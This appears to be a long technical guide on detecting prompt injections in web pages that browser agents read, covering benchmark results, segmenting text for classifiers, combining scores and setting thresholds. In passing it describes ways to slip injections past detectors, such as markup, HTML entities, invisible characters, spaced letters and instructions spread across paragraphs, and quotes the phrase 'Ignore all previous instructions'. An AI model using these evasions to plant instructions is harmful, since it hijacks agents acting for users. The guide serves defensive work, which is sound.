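### What markup does to a classifier

When the agent reads extracted text and the developer can choose whether to scan that text or the page source, scanning the text takes much less compute. The kettle guide's source fills about 118 windows, while its extracted text fills 16. The extracted text also looks more like the prompts and e-mails that most injection classifiers were trained on.

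Scanning page source isn't a safe substitute for scanning the extracted text, because markup can hide an injection from a classifier even when every word of it is present. The guide has 7.5 tokens of source for each token of text. If the planted review has markup as dense as the page's average, its 40 tokens are spread over about 300. An attacker can break up the text further by putting empty tags inside words, or by writing `&#73;gnore`, which a browser or extractor turns into "Ignore". The classifier then receives fragments of a sentence that the agent receives intact.

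In work on filtering training data, *Anti-AI in the Wild* measured the perplexity of web pages, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. HTML tags are so predictable that pages of machine-made gibberish from crawler traps scored like ordinary writing with the tags left in. Removing the tags roughly doubled these pages' median perplexity, raising it above the filter's cutoff. An injection classifier computes a different score, but tags could dominate it in a similar way if the classifier never learned to ignore them.

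Markup seems to help large language models resist injections. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained 100 different injections, giving each page in four forms. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on HTML. The researchers suggest that HTML shows the model that an instruction sits in a comment or a hidden element.

Failures account for part of the difference, since 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so errors explain little of the gap unless the long pages were unusually dangerous. Scanning extracted text may therefore take less compute, but an agent that reads it may also be easier to fool.

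### BrowseSafe++ and its detector

Comparing views of a page fairly requires the same injections in each view. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University built BrowseSafe++ for this purpose. They started with about 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read. After removing duplicates, they had three language models classify each page twice and kept the 58,036 pages where at least four of the six votes were for an injection. They then rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy, kept the injection word for word, and made a clean copy of every attacked page. With some pages from an earlier benchmark, this produced 38,675 pairs of attacked and clean pages, each as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

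Their 0.8-billion-parameter text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, trained on a crop around each injection together with the matching part of the clean copy. If $f(x^+)$ is its raw score for the attacked crop and $f(x^-)$ its raw score for the clean one, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^+),1) + \mathrm{BCE}(f(x^-),0)\right] + \lambda\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,m-f(x^+)+f(x^-)}\right).$$

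BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for a wrong classification. The last term penalises the detector when the attacked crop doesn't outscore its clean copy by a clear margin. The team set $m$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to 0.75. If the attacked crop has a raw score of 2 and the clean copy has −1, the logarithm is 0.08, but if both score 1, it is 0.97. A detector that reacts to a page's subject or harmless buttons gives both crops similar scores, so this term trains it to respond to the injection.

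At test time, the detector's 512-token windows overlap, and the page's score is the highest score of any window. The larger models in the comparison received the page in one request, with Markdown cut at 40,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 tokens. The kettle guide's text would fit within that limit. Jev 1.13, a model that only classifies, couldn't process 11.65% of the HTML pages and 0.10% of the Markdown pages. The HTML failures were mostly due to pages exceeding its length limit.

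The results below include F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). A perfect F1 is 100. The recall figures are calculated from the other two columns, which is possible because the test set has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.

| Detector | View | F1 | Recall (pages) | False-positive rate (pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98.29 | 97.9% | 1.35% |
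| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 93.26 | 93.8% | 7.40% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 92.98 | 91.9% | 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 91.55 | 96.5% | 14.32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Markdown | 91.30 | 96.7% | 15.10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accessibility tree | 91.55 | 96.1% | 13.82% |

BrowseSafe-Guard does best on HTML by a wide margin. The gap is easier to see at a second, stricter threshold, where the false-positive rate is close to 1% in every view. Recall is then about 97% on HTML and 84% on each of the other views. This suggests that tags don't necessarily confuse a small classifier. The detector was trained on HTML, so its result doesn't carry over to one trained on chat prompts.

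GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, performed about the same across views. The injections are therefore not inherently much harder to recognise in Markdown, and BrowseSafe-Guard must have learned something useful from the HTML. It may have learned that instructions in odd places are suspicious, which would be an advantage of scanning source, or it may have learned traces of how the team inserted the injections. Those traces could disappear on conversion to Markdown and wouldn't exist on a real page. The published results aren't enough to determine which it learned.

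The drop in recall on Markdown also varied by type of attack. Chen and colleagues report a drop of about 14 to 16 percentage points for three types, including "preference overrides" such as the request in the kettle guide, but only 4 points for explicit "ignore previous" attacks. The Markdown limit of 40,000 characters may account for some of this if the affected pages were longer.

A second version of BrowseSafe-Guard, trained on screenshots, reached an F1 of 93.32 from images alone, with a false-positive rate of 6.08%. GPT-5.4 nano, a small general model, scored 37.53 on screenshots, down from 78.43 on its best text view. *SnapGuard* reports an F1 of 75 for a much lighter method, but on different pages and attacks.

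Several things limit how well the benchmark's results apply to real browsing. Perplexity makes both the browser agent and the top-scoring detector. That detector was trained on pages from the same pipeline as the test pages, while its competitors were only prompted. Most candidate pages were collected because an existing classifier had flagged them, so the benchmark probably contains few attacks that classifiers tend to miss.

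The most important limit here is that BrowseSafe++ measures how well detectors recognise injections that survived conversion, but not how many injections an extractor removes. If an injection didn't appear in all four views, the team moved it to another part of the page and tried again, discarding the pair after three failures. This step, which also checked that the clean copies were harmless, reduced the number of pairs from live websites from 48,092 to 33,561. At least some placement labels probably describe where the injection was before the move, because an HTML comment cannot appear in a screenshot.

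### Flagging a page when any view looks suspicious

Scanning several views of a page and flagging it if any view's score exceeds the threshold catches more attacks than scanning a single view. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, Chen and colleagues found that combining the three text views this way raised recall to 87.68%, from 73.70% for the best single view.

They give no false-positive rate for the combination, but it can't be lower than the rate for any single view. The model wrongly flagged 30.34% of clean pages in HTML, 14.84% in Markdown and 34.95% as accessibility trees. The combined rate is therefore at least 34.95%, and would be about 61% if errors in different views were independent. The errors are probably correlated, since all the views come from the same page, so the true rate is likely between those figures. A shopping agent that loses at least a third of its clean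 pages isn't very useful.

A better detector gains less from scanning the other views. BrowseSafe-Guard already catches 97.9% of the attacks on HTML, so adding those views could catch at most another 2.1% of them. At the thresholds in the table, the false-positive rate would rise from 1.35% to at least 7.40%. Extra views make sense when the agent's model receives them, or when the developer raises the thresholds enough to offset the added false positives.

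### Scanning the string the agent receives

The simplest way to follow the rule is to put the classifier between the fetching tool and the model, and to scan the exact string that is about to enter the model's input. The classifier and the model then get their text from the same extractor, and the classifier spends no time on content the agent will never read.

This also removes the need to fetch the page a second time. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site can serve an injection to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, so a scanner that makes its own request may get the harmless version. Even a page that is the same for every visitor can change between requests. When they checked again in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in HTML elements were gone.

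Three cases need extra care:

- **Agents with more than one view.** If the model receives an accessibility tree and a screenshot, both need scanning.
- **Tools that summarise.** Some fetching tools use a smaller language model to shorten the page first. That model reads the page too, so the scan has to come before it.
- **Invisible characters.** *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* lists Unicode characters that display as nothing and can carry a message. A classifier's tokenizer may reduce them to an "unknown" token, so the classifier can receive the exact string and still lose the instruction. A developer can strip such characters from the string before both the scan and the model.

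Scanning only this string loses the evidence that text was hidden. A developer can recover some of it by collecting comments, attributes, metadata and structured data from the page source and scanning them as a separate stream. If the kettle guide had 3,000 tokens of such material, the two streams would total 11,000 tokens instead of 60,000, and neither would surround an injection with tags. Khodayari and colleagues recommend inspecting non-visible content first, though they didn't test a scanner that does so.

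Most attributes are only a few words long, and some detectors flag text just because it is short, as Heimann and colleagues found with Prompt Guard 1. Joining many attributes into one segment should reduce these false alarms. If the agent reads page source, the side stream also has to include scripts, since 318 of the injections in the April 2026 study were in JavaScript comments.

If the agent's model receives page source, a flag in the side stream is as serious as one in the main text. If the model receives only extracted text, a comment that tells crawlers to return random numbers can't affect the answer about kettles, and blocking the guide would deprive the user of a good source. The developer can still respond to the flag by lowering the threshold for the text that the model will read.

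## Cutting the text into segments

The kettle guide's 8,000 tokens of extracted text won't fit in a 512-token window, so the scanner has to cut the text into segments and score each one separately. If a cut falls in the middle of the planted review, each segment gets only part of the instruction, and each part may look harmless on its own. Developers usually guard against this by overlapping neighbouring segments, so that an instruction cut off in one segment appears whole in the next.

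### The procedure

The number of tokens that two consecutive segments share is the overlap, and the distance between their starts is the stride.

1. Tokenize the whole text with the classifier's own tokenizer, with truncation off and without the special marker tokens. Another model's tokenizer would give a different count for the same words.
2. Subtract the tokens that the software will add to every input. For a 512-token window with two markers, that leaves 510.
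3. Choose a segment length $w$ that fits in this space and an overlap $o$ smaller than $w$. The stride is $s = w - o$.
4. Start segments at tokens $0, s, 2s$ and so on, and stop at the first segment that reaches the end of the text.
5. Add the markers to each segment and pass the token numbers straight to the classifier, without turning them back into text.
6. Store the position of each segment's first and last token, along with the characters they came from.

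Step 2 needs more care when the classifier expects a template around the text. Prismor, for example, is a small generative model that reads its input as a chat prompt. According to Liu, the code in Prismor's model card cuts the whole prompt at 512 tokens, which removes the closing part of the template from long inputs. Liu shortened only the text and kept the template intact. A scanner should do the same by subtracting the template's length from the token limit before it chooses $w$.

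### How many segments, and what they keep whole

The first segment covers $w$ tokens and each later one adds up to $s$ new ones. A text of $L$ tokens, with $L$ greater than $w$, therefore needs

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{L - w}{s} \right\rceil + 1$$

segments, where the brackets mean rounding up. With $w = 510$ and $o = 128$, the stride is 382. The guide's extracted text needs $\lceil 7490/382 \rceil + 1 = 21$ segments and its 60,000 tokens of source need $\lceil 59490/382 \rceil + 1 = 157$. Without overlap, the counts would be 16 and 118.

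The extra segments guarantee that any passage of up to $o + 1$ tokens lies whole in at least one segment. Consider the last segment that starts at or before the beginning of the passage. If no later segment exists, this one runs to the end of the text and so contains the whole passage. Otherwise, the passage begins before the next segment starts, so it begins at most $s - 1$ tokens into this one. That leaves room for at least $w - (s - 1) = o + 1$ tokens. In the example, the guarantee covers passages of up to 129 tokens, or about 500 characters of English.

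Without overlap, a cut would split a 40-token instruction at 39 of every 510 starting positions, or 7.6% of the time. An overlap of 39 tokens would be enough to prevent this. The larger overlap keeps injections of up to $o + 1$ tokens whole in at least one segment, and its protection weakens gradually for longer ones. A passage of $p$ tokens, longer than $o + 1$ but no longer than $w$, is split at $p - o - 1$ of every $s$ starting positions, but one segment still contains at least $(p + o)/2$ of its tokens. A 200-token injection is therefore split about 19% of the time, with at least 164 of its tokens in one segment.

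An attacker can get around the guarantee by spreading an instruction out. If the request to recommend a kettle begins in one paragraph and ends 600 tokens later, no 510-token segment can contain all of it.

### Tracing a flag back to the page

Suppose the injected instruction occupies tokens 5,360 to 5,399, counting from 0. One segment runs from token 4,966 to 5,475 and the next starts at 5,348, so both contain all of it. If both score high and the segments on either side of them score low, the injection is probably in the 128 tokens they share. A person checking the flag can then read about 100 words instead of 6,000.

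Mapping tokens back to characters requires a record of each token's position in the text, which many tokenizers can return. Any clean-up, such as stripping invisible characters, should happen before tokenizing, or the stored positions won't match the cleaned text. Tracing a flag back to the HTML also requires the extractor to record which element each piece of text came from.

Searching the page for the flagged words is less reliable. Liu first tried to label tool outputs by looking for the exact injected string. One benchmark's software re-wraps long text across lines, so the search found no matches and Liu mislabelled every output carrying one of the attack templates as harmless. A search of the original HTML could likewise miss words that an extractor has reformatted.

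### Short segments or long ones

Short segments reduce dilution. In the earlier rough attention calculation, a 40-token instruction gets 7.8% of the weight in a 510-token segment and 31% in a 128-token one. But even 128 tokens may be too long for some detectors, since about 150 tokens of ordinary prose reduced ProtectAI v2's score to almost zero in Biswas's test.

Short segments lose context, which can cause both false alarms and missed attacks. A security article may introduce a list of sample attacks with a sentence explaining what they are. If the explanation and the samples fall in different segments, the samples look like a real attack. On a malicious page, one paragraph might say that lines marked "final" come from the assistant's developer, and a later line might read "final: choose the steel kettle". On its own, the later line looks like a shopping tip.

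Segment length alone can also affect the score. Prompt Guard 1 tends to flag text just because it is short, so very short segments would probably produce many false alarms. Shortening the segments may also require a different threshold. NeuralTrust cautions that the 1% false-positive target for its classifier applies only to its validation data, and shorter segments resemble that data less.

The window length used in training is a sensible place to start, but matching it doesn't guarantee good results. *injection-aware-mpnet*, by Hugging Face user goodwiinz, describes a detector that was trained on 256-token windows and scans in windows of the same length. It caught 96.4% and 100% of the injections in two collections of 1,000 each. On BrowseSafe, a set of long HTML pages, it caught 51.3% and wrongly flagged 23.6% of the clean pages.

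goodwiinz attributes the weak result to the training labels. Public datasets mark a whole page as attacked without marking the passage, so most windows cut from an attacked page contain no injection at all. As a workaround, goodwiinz used the previous version of the classifier to find the highest-scoring window in each attacked page and trained on that window. Recall rose from 37.6% to 51.3%, but this method can't find injections to which the earlier classifier gave low scores. BrowseSafe-Guard, which did have the position of each injection in training, reached much higher recall. That result comes from different pages and a different model, so it can't settle how much the labels matter, but goodwiinz's explanation is plausible.

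For a DeBERTa classifier trained at 512 tokens, 510 tokens is therefore the natural segment length to try first. If the insertion test described earlier shows that an injection scores high alone but low inside a segment, the developer has a reason to try shorter segments.

### Fixed cuts or cuts at paragraphs

Fixed-length cuts are easy to program and make the number of segments predictable, but they are placed without regard to meaning, so they can separate an attack from the words that make it detectable. For example, ProtectAI v1 reacts strongly to the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions.", so a segment that starts just after it may score low. Overlapping the segments solves this problem, because the neighbouring segment then contains both the phrase and the rest of the attack.

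Cutting a sentence can cause a false alarm even when segments overlap. Suppose the kettle guide contains the warning "Do not ignore the instructions above about limescale." If a segment starts at "ignore", the classifier receives what looks like an order to ignore instructions. The previous segment contains the full warning and may score low. But under the common maximum rule, the page gets the highest score of any segment, so the broken sentence can still get the page flagged.

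Cutting through markup causes similar problems when the agent reads page source. If a cut falls inside a comment, the second segment contains the rest of the comment without the opening `<!--`, so the comment looks like ordinary prose. If a cut falls inside `<p style="display:none">`, the second segment might start with `:none">`, and neither segment shows that the paragraph is hidden.

Some segments of a page's source will contain little except markup, and classifiers can score these high even when the page is clean. Liu tested detectors on pieces of README files, the introductory pages of software projects. The pieces that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links. Removing the markup lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate on the README pieces from 24.6% to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's from 9.8% to 4.2%. So when the agent reads extracted text, the scanner should cut after extraction,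 when no tags are left to split. When the agent reads source, the scanner should at least cut between tags.

Cutting at paragraphs or page elements keeps sentences whole and often puts a review in a segment with few unrelated words. Protect AI's LLM Guard has an option to cut the text into even smaller pieces, sentence by sentence. WebSentinel, a detector discussed later, works with page elements. The drawback is that page elements can range from a one-word button to a block of text longer than the window.

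Attackers also control the element boundaries in anything they write. An attacker who knows that the scanner scores each paragraph separately can spread one instruction over five short paragraphs, which the agent's model will still read as one request.

A reasonable compromise is to pack whole paragraphs into a segment until the next one would exceed $w$, then start the next segment with the last paragraph of the previous one. The formulas still work if every length is measured in paragraphs. If the guide had 100 paragraphs of 80 tokens, six would fit in each segment. With one shared paragraph, the stride would be five and the guide would need $\lceil 94/5 \rceil + 1 = 20$ segments. Any two neighbouring paragraphs would appear together in at least one segment, but five short paragraphs might not, so the overlap should be measured in tokens when paragraphs are very short. Any paragraph longer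 than $w$ still needs fixed cuts.

### Scanning at two lengths

A developer can scan with both short segments, to limit dilution, and long ones, to hold longer attacks and their context. For the kettle guide, 128-token segments with a 64-token overlap would add 124 segments to the 21 long ones. The classifier would then process about 26,400 tokens of page text instead of 10,600, or 2.5 times as many.

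When a page is scanned in both short and long segments, each length needs its own threshold, set using clean segments of that length. Comparing the two results can help explain a flag. If only a short segment scores high, the long one may have diluted a real injection, or the short one may have lost the context that made the text harmless. If only the long segment scores high, the attack may depend on text that the short segments split up. A person still has to read the passage to decide whether it is an injection.

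The second scan helps only with attacks that the classifier recognises at one segment length but not the other. It also gives each clean page more chances of a false alarm, so it makes most sense after a test has shown that the classifier catches different injections in short and long segments.

### Settings in published tools

F5, a network and security software company, has two injection detectors in its AI gateway, which checks traffic on its way to a language model. The processor in F5's *Prompt Injection* cuts text into segments of 32 to 512 tokens, 128 by default. The experimental one in F5's *Prompt Guard* accepts the same range but defaults to 512. Both use a sliding window, with a default overlap of half the segment length.

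F5 also uses overlap so that if an attack crosses the boundary between two segments, an overlapping one should contain it. It warns that too much overlap makes the model process the same tokens repeatedly without necessarily improving its predictions. The overlap can't exceed the segment length minus one, because the stride must be at least one token. At that maximum, with $w = 510$, the kettle guide would need 7,491 segments.

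F5 says segment length depends on the model's limit and on how much context the task needs, and it recommends testing on representative data. It doesn't explain why the defaults differ by a factor of four. With the shorter default, any injection longer than 128 tokens gets split no matter where it starts.

The documentation for Sheltron (sheltron-ai's *prompt-guard-68m*) recommends splitting inputs longer than 1,024 tokens into overlapping windows with a stride of 768 tokens, for an overlap of 256. goodwiinz uses 256-token windows with a stride of 192, for an overlap of 64.

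| Setting | Segment | Overlap | Longest passage always kept whole | Segments: extracted text | Segments: source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 Prompt Injection (default) | 128 | 64 | 65 | 124 | 937 |
| goodwiinz | 256 | 64 | 65 | 42 | 313 |
| Worked example | 510 | 128 | 129 | 21 | 157 |
| F5 Prompt Guard (default) | 512 | 256 | 257 | 31 | 234 |
| Sheltron | 1,024 | 256 | 257 | 11 | 78 |

The counts treat each documented length as tokens of page text and assume that every tokenizer gives the same total, so actual counts will differ a little. All four published settings would keep the 40-token instruction whole. Their overlaps range from a quarter to half of the segment, and none has a published test against other overlaps on the same pages.

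Sheltron's input also includes tokens that mark what kind of source the text came from. When Liu labelled clean tool outputs as tool results instead of "other", the false-positive rate fell from 28.6% to 10.6% on one benchmark and from 85.6% to 4.4% on another. If the software adds the source token before cutting the text, only the first segment will contain it. A developer should cut the page text first and then add the token to every segment, which leaves slightly less room for text and slightly less overlap at the same stride.

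### Meta's helper code

Meta points developers to helper functions in `inference.py`, but its documentation gives no segment length or overlap. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard* documents what appears to be an adaptation of this code, with a jailbreak-scoring function that has the same name as Meta's. DragonHPC's version splits text of any length into segments, processes up to 16 at a time and keeps the highest score.

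Neither set of documentation states whether the chunks are measured in characters or tokens, or whether they overlap. If they don't overlap, cutting the kettle guide every 512 characters would yield about 63 pieces of roughly 128 tokens each, and a 160-character instruction would be split 31% of the time. Cutting every 512 tokens would yield 16 pieces, and the instruction would be split 7.6% of the time.

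A developer can check whether the splitting function counts characters or tokens by running it on 2,000 characters of plain English and printing the chunks. It counts characters if it returns four chunks and tokens if it returns one. Running it on a longer text will show whether consecutive chunks overlap.

DragonHPC's version also has separate functions for jailbreaks and indirect injections, and the second is intended for web searches and tool outputs. It has an option to remove spaces that break up words, because attackers had used them to make Prompt Guard score an attack as benign. This option is in the function that processes batches of chunks, so the spaces are probably removed after the text is cut. If an attacker puts a space between every letter, a 160-character instruction could become about 130 tokens, just over the 129 that the worked example keeps whole. Removing the extra spaces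 before cutting avoids this.

### Common mistakes and their symptoms

Most segmentation mistakes produce no error message. The software scores every segment it makes and does not indicate when a segment is missing or too short. The effects below are for the guide's extracted text, with $w = 510$ and $o = 128$ unless the row gives other settings.

| Mistake | Effect | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Counting characters as tokens | Segments hold about 128 tokens, and only passages of up to about 32 tokens stay whole | 84 segments instead of 21 |
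| Stopping when a full segment no longer fits | The scanner skips the last 232 tokens | An injection at the very end leaves the page's score unchanged |
| Continuing after a segment has reached the end (with an overlap of 255) | A needless last segment of 95 tokens repeats text that the previous one contains | 32 segments instead of 31, and odd flags at the ends of pages |
| Forgetting the marker tokens | Full segments exceed the window by two tokens | An error, or two missing tokens at the end of each segment |
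| Turning tokens back into text and tokenizing again | Segment lengths can change, and truncation may remove the excess | A segment's score differs between the two routes |

Estimating the number of tokens from characters can also give too low a count. At four characters per token, 2,040 characters of English make about 510 tokens. Code, web addresses or text in another language may average only two characters per token, in which case 2,040 characters make 1,020 tokens and truncation drops half of them.

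In Hugging Face's tokenizers, the `stride` setting is the overlap, the number of tokens that segments share, rather than the distance the window moves. If a developer enters Sheltron's stride of 768 there, the window moves only about 254 tokens at a time, and the kettle guide needs about 29 segments instead of 11.

Several of these mistakes occur together in Tessl's *Prompt Guard*, a page of instructions and sample code for AI coding assistants. Its function for long texts tokenizes the page with the markers included, then takes a 512-token piece starting every 256 tokens. It turns each piece back into text and tokenizes it again, truncating at 512 tokens. The second pass adds new markers, so a full piece loses at least two tokens of page text. The next piece contains the missing tokens because the pieces overlap by half, but without overlap those tokens would never reach the classifier.

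Tessl's loop also continues after a piece has reached the end of the text. It splits the kettle guide into 32 pieces when 31 would be enough. The last piece has only 65 tokens of page text, all of which are already in the previous piece. Because the code uses Prompt Guard 1, this short piece is among the most likely to cause a false alarm. The function also uses only the jailbreak score, although another part of Tessl's page adds the injection score for third-party content. The planted kettle review fits the definition of the injection label, so the function might miss it even if every cut were in the right place.

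goodwiinz's code also turns windows back into text. Each holds 256 tokens of page text, and the model's limit is 256 tokens in total, so the added markers probably push out two. The overlap covers these too, which reduces the longest passage always kept whole from 65 tokens to 63.

A few automatic checks catch nearly all of these errors. The number of segments should match the formula, and no segment should exceed the window, including its markers. Removing the shared tokens and joining the segments should reproduce the original token list exactly. These checks should run on the token IDs that enter the classifier, after any re-tokenizing and truncation, because the segments in Tessl's code would have passed a length check before that point.

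## Combining segment scores without too many false alarms

After the classifier scores the 21 segments of the kettle guide's extracted text, the scanner has to combine the scores into one decision about the page. The usual method is the maximum rule, which gives the page its highest segment score, so a single segment above the threshold flags the page.

Taking the maximum segment score suits the threat, because the agent can obey a 40-token instruction however many harmless reviews surround it. Averaging would let the reviews' low scores hide the attack. If one segment scores 0.99 and the other 20 score 0.01, the maximum is 0.99 but the average is 0.057. With the 157 segments of the page source, the maximum would still be 0.99, but the average would fall to 0.016.

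DragonHPC's adaptation of Meta's code uses the maximum rule, as did Liu when running Prompt Guard and Sheltron on long inputs. For third-party text, both add Prompt Guard 1's injection and jailbreak scores within each segment, then take the highest total. Adding the page's highest injection score to its highest jailbreak score instead could combine scores from two different segments and give a total above 1.

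### The price of many segments

Every extra segment gives a clean page another chance of a false alarm. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate for segments, and suppose for now that errors on different segments are independent. A clean segment passes with probability $1 - a$, and all $n$ segments of a clean page pass with probability $(1 - a)^n$. The false-positive rate for pages is therefore

$$F = 1 - (1 - a)^n.$$

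Solving for $a$ gives the segment rate that a developer needs for a chosen page rate:

$$a = 1 - (1 - F)^{1/n}.$$

| False-positive rate (segments) | Page rate: extracted text, 21 segments | Page rate: source, 157 segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.0% | 79.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.048% | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.0064% | 0.13% | 1.0% |

If a developer sets the threshold so that 1% of clean segments score above it, the scanner will wrongly flag about one in five clean guides when it scans extracted text, and about four in five when it scans page source. To wrongly flag only 1% of clean guides, the classifier must flag no more than about one clean segment in 2,090 for extracted text and one in 15,600 for source.

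The same arithmetic applies when an agent opens several pages for one task. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1% per page, an agent that reads ten guides has a 19% chance of losing at least one.

False alarms also inflate recall on long pages. A classifier that detects no injections but wrongly flags 1% of segments would still flag about 79% of attacked pages with 157 segments each.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* gives both formulas and measurements to compare them with. Its detector, DeFuse, uses 15-word windows that start every five words. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5. The last column is calculated from the other two with the second formula.

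| Words | Windows in a clean document | Clean documents flagged | Implied rate per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 2.0% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 2.1% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | n/a |

The implied rate stays close to 2% from 100 words to 1,000, so the formula describes these documents well. Neighbouring windows share ten of their fifteen words and must often fail together, but this overlap lowers the implied rate by about the same factor at every length, except in the shortest documents. The test documents were also slices of a large pool of e-mails, so a long one probably mixed many messages. A web page usually keeps to one subject, and the formula can be badly wrong there.

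### False alarms cluster on certain pages

Suppose that 1% of clean pages are articles about prompt injection, and that the classifier flags 10% of the segments in those articles and none elsewhere. The average false alarm rate per segment is then 0.1%. For clean pages with 21 segments, the formula gives a false alarm rate of 2.1% per page, but the actual rate is 0.89% because only the articles can trigger a flag. For pages with 157 segments, the formula gives 14.5%, and the actual rate is 1.0%.

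If a page has $n$ segments with an average false-alarm rate of $a$, the page's false-alarm rate can be anywhere from $a$, when all the segments raise false alarms together, to $na$ (or 100%, if that is lower), when no two ever do. A developer can't tell from the segment rate alone where in this range a scanner falls.

Liu's results show how much the clustering of false alarms can differ between detectors. The test replayed 97 clean tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, which produced 339 tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 30.1% of the outputs and Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9%. Yet ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks, and Prompt Guard 1 only 53.6%. Both detectors scanned the same outputs, so Prompt Guard 1's false alarms must have been concentrated in fewer tasks. The same arithmetic applies to segments within a page as to outputs within a task.

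The segment rate also changes with the kind of text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of short pieces of educational web pages, but 66.9% of clean tool outputs from a second agent benchmark. A rate measured on one kind of text is therefore a poor input to the formula for another kind.

Both effects probably contributed to a result in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. The team chose a threshold for DeFuse that was expected to flag 5% of clean Enron e-mails, then applied it to other collections at their natural lengths.

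| Collection | Median words | Clean documents flagged | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails | 200 | 5.8% | (starting point) |
| C4 (web pages) | 212 | 17.7% | 6% |
| Wikipedia | 979 | 46.0% | 26% |
| Government reports | 6,690 | 83.9% | 88% |

The paper attributes the increase to the number of windows, not the subject matter. The predictions in the last column partly support this. They assume Enron's implied rate per window and a document of median length, and they are close for the government reports but far too low for C4, where the typical page is hardly longer than an Enron e-mail. Some C4 pages may be much longer than the median, or web text may trigger the detector more often.

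### Setting the threshold on whole pages

A developer can avoid assuming independence by measuring false alarms on whole pages from the start.

1. Collect clean pages of the kind the agent opens, at full length and in the view that the scanner will receive.
2. Run the complete scanner on each page, including the cutting, and record the page's highest segment score.
3. Sort these scores. With 1,000 pages and a target of 1%, set the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten pages above it.
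4. Measure the rate again on clean pages that played no part in choosing the threshold.

A threshold chosen from the recorded scores already accounts for any clustering in them, but the measured false-alarm rate holds only for similar pages. A threshold chosen on 300-word news items will flag too many harmless longer pages, such as kettle guides.

*IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, sets its thresholds this way, using 80,000 human-written documents, 10,000 in each format. Because the resulting false positive rate may not carry over to new material, it reports the actual rate in every later test. It sets a threshold only where at least 25 false positives are expected, which requires at least 2,500 clean documents for a 1% target.

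The maximum rule makes it hard to set a threshold, because it keeps only the highest segment score and many classifiers give scores very close to 1. In one test of DeFuse, 4.5% of the harmless tool outputs scored 0.9999 or more, and the team couldn't find a threshold that flagged 1% of them. They had to use a much stricter threshold that flagged 0.10%, and 25.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 3.0% at a 5% false-positive rate.

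Storing more precise scores may help. Converting a score $s$ to $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ spreads out scores near 1, so 0.999 becomes 6.9 and 0.99988 becomes 9.0. For a classifier with two labels, this value is $z_m - z_b$, the difference between its two raw outputs. Saving this difference avoids rounding the scores of two different pages to the same 1.000.

### How many flags are right

Suppose one page in 10,000 carries an injection, and the scanner catches 90% of injected pages and wrongly flags 2.1% of clean ones. In a million pages, it would catch 90 of the 100 injected pages and flag about 21,000 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only 0.4% of its flags would be right. At the 14.5% false-positive rate for page source, that share would fall to 0.06%.

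For half the flags to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag only 90 clean pages in the million, or about one in 11,000. With 21 independent segments per page, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 233,000 clean segments.

The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and the real rate depends on what the agent reads. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl by keyword and confirmed injections at about one address in 100,000, which they consider a lower bound. An agent that reads e-mail or user reviews may encounter far more. But if attacks are as rare as in Common Crawl, a person who checks flags will spend nearly all their time on clean pages, and a system that drops flagged pages will mostly drop clean ones.

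### Judging detectors at very low false-positive rates

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that because attacks are rare, developers should compare detectors at false-positive rates of 1% and below. They tested existing detectors, and several of their own, on about 24,000 prompts, some with injections and some without. Their results predate Prompt Guard 2 and are out of date, but their argument matters even more when a page is scanned in segments.

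At the default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 1 caught 22.8% of the injections and flagged 2.9% of the clean prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.999 lowered these rates to 17.0% and 1.8%. Getting the false-positive rate down to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which reduced recall to 12.8%, compared with 71% in Meta's own test.

The table includes AUC, the probability that a random attacked item scores higher than a random clean one. The other columns show recall at three false-positive rates.

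| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% | No usable threshold |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | No usable threshold |
| PromptShield (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Prompt Guard 1 has a clearly higher AUC than InjecGuard (which gave the same scores as PIGuard on every input Liu tried), but catches fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. AUC covers every threshold, including those that would flag a third of clean text, so a detector can get a high AUC by performing well at thresholds no developer would use.

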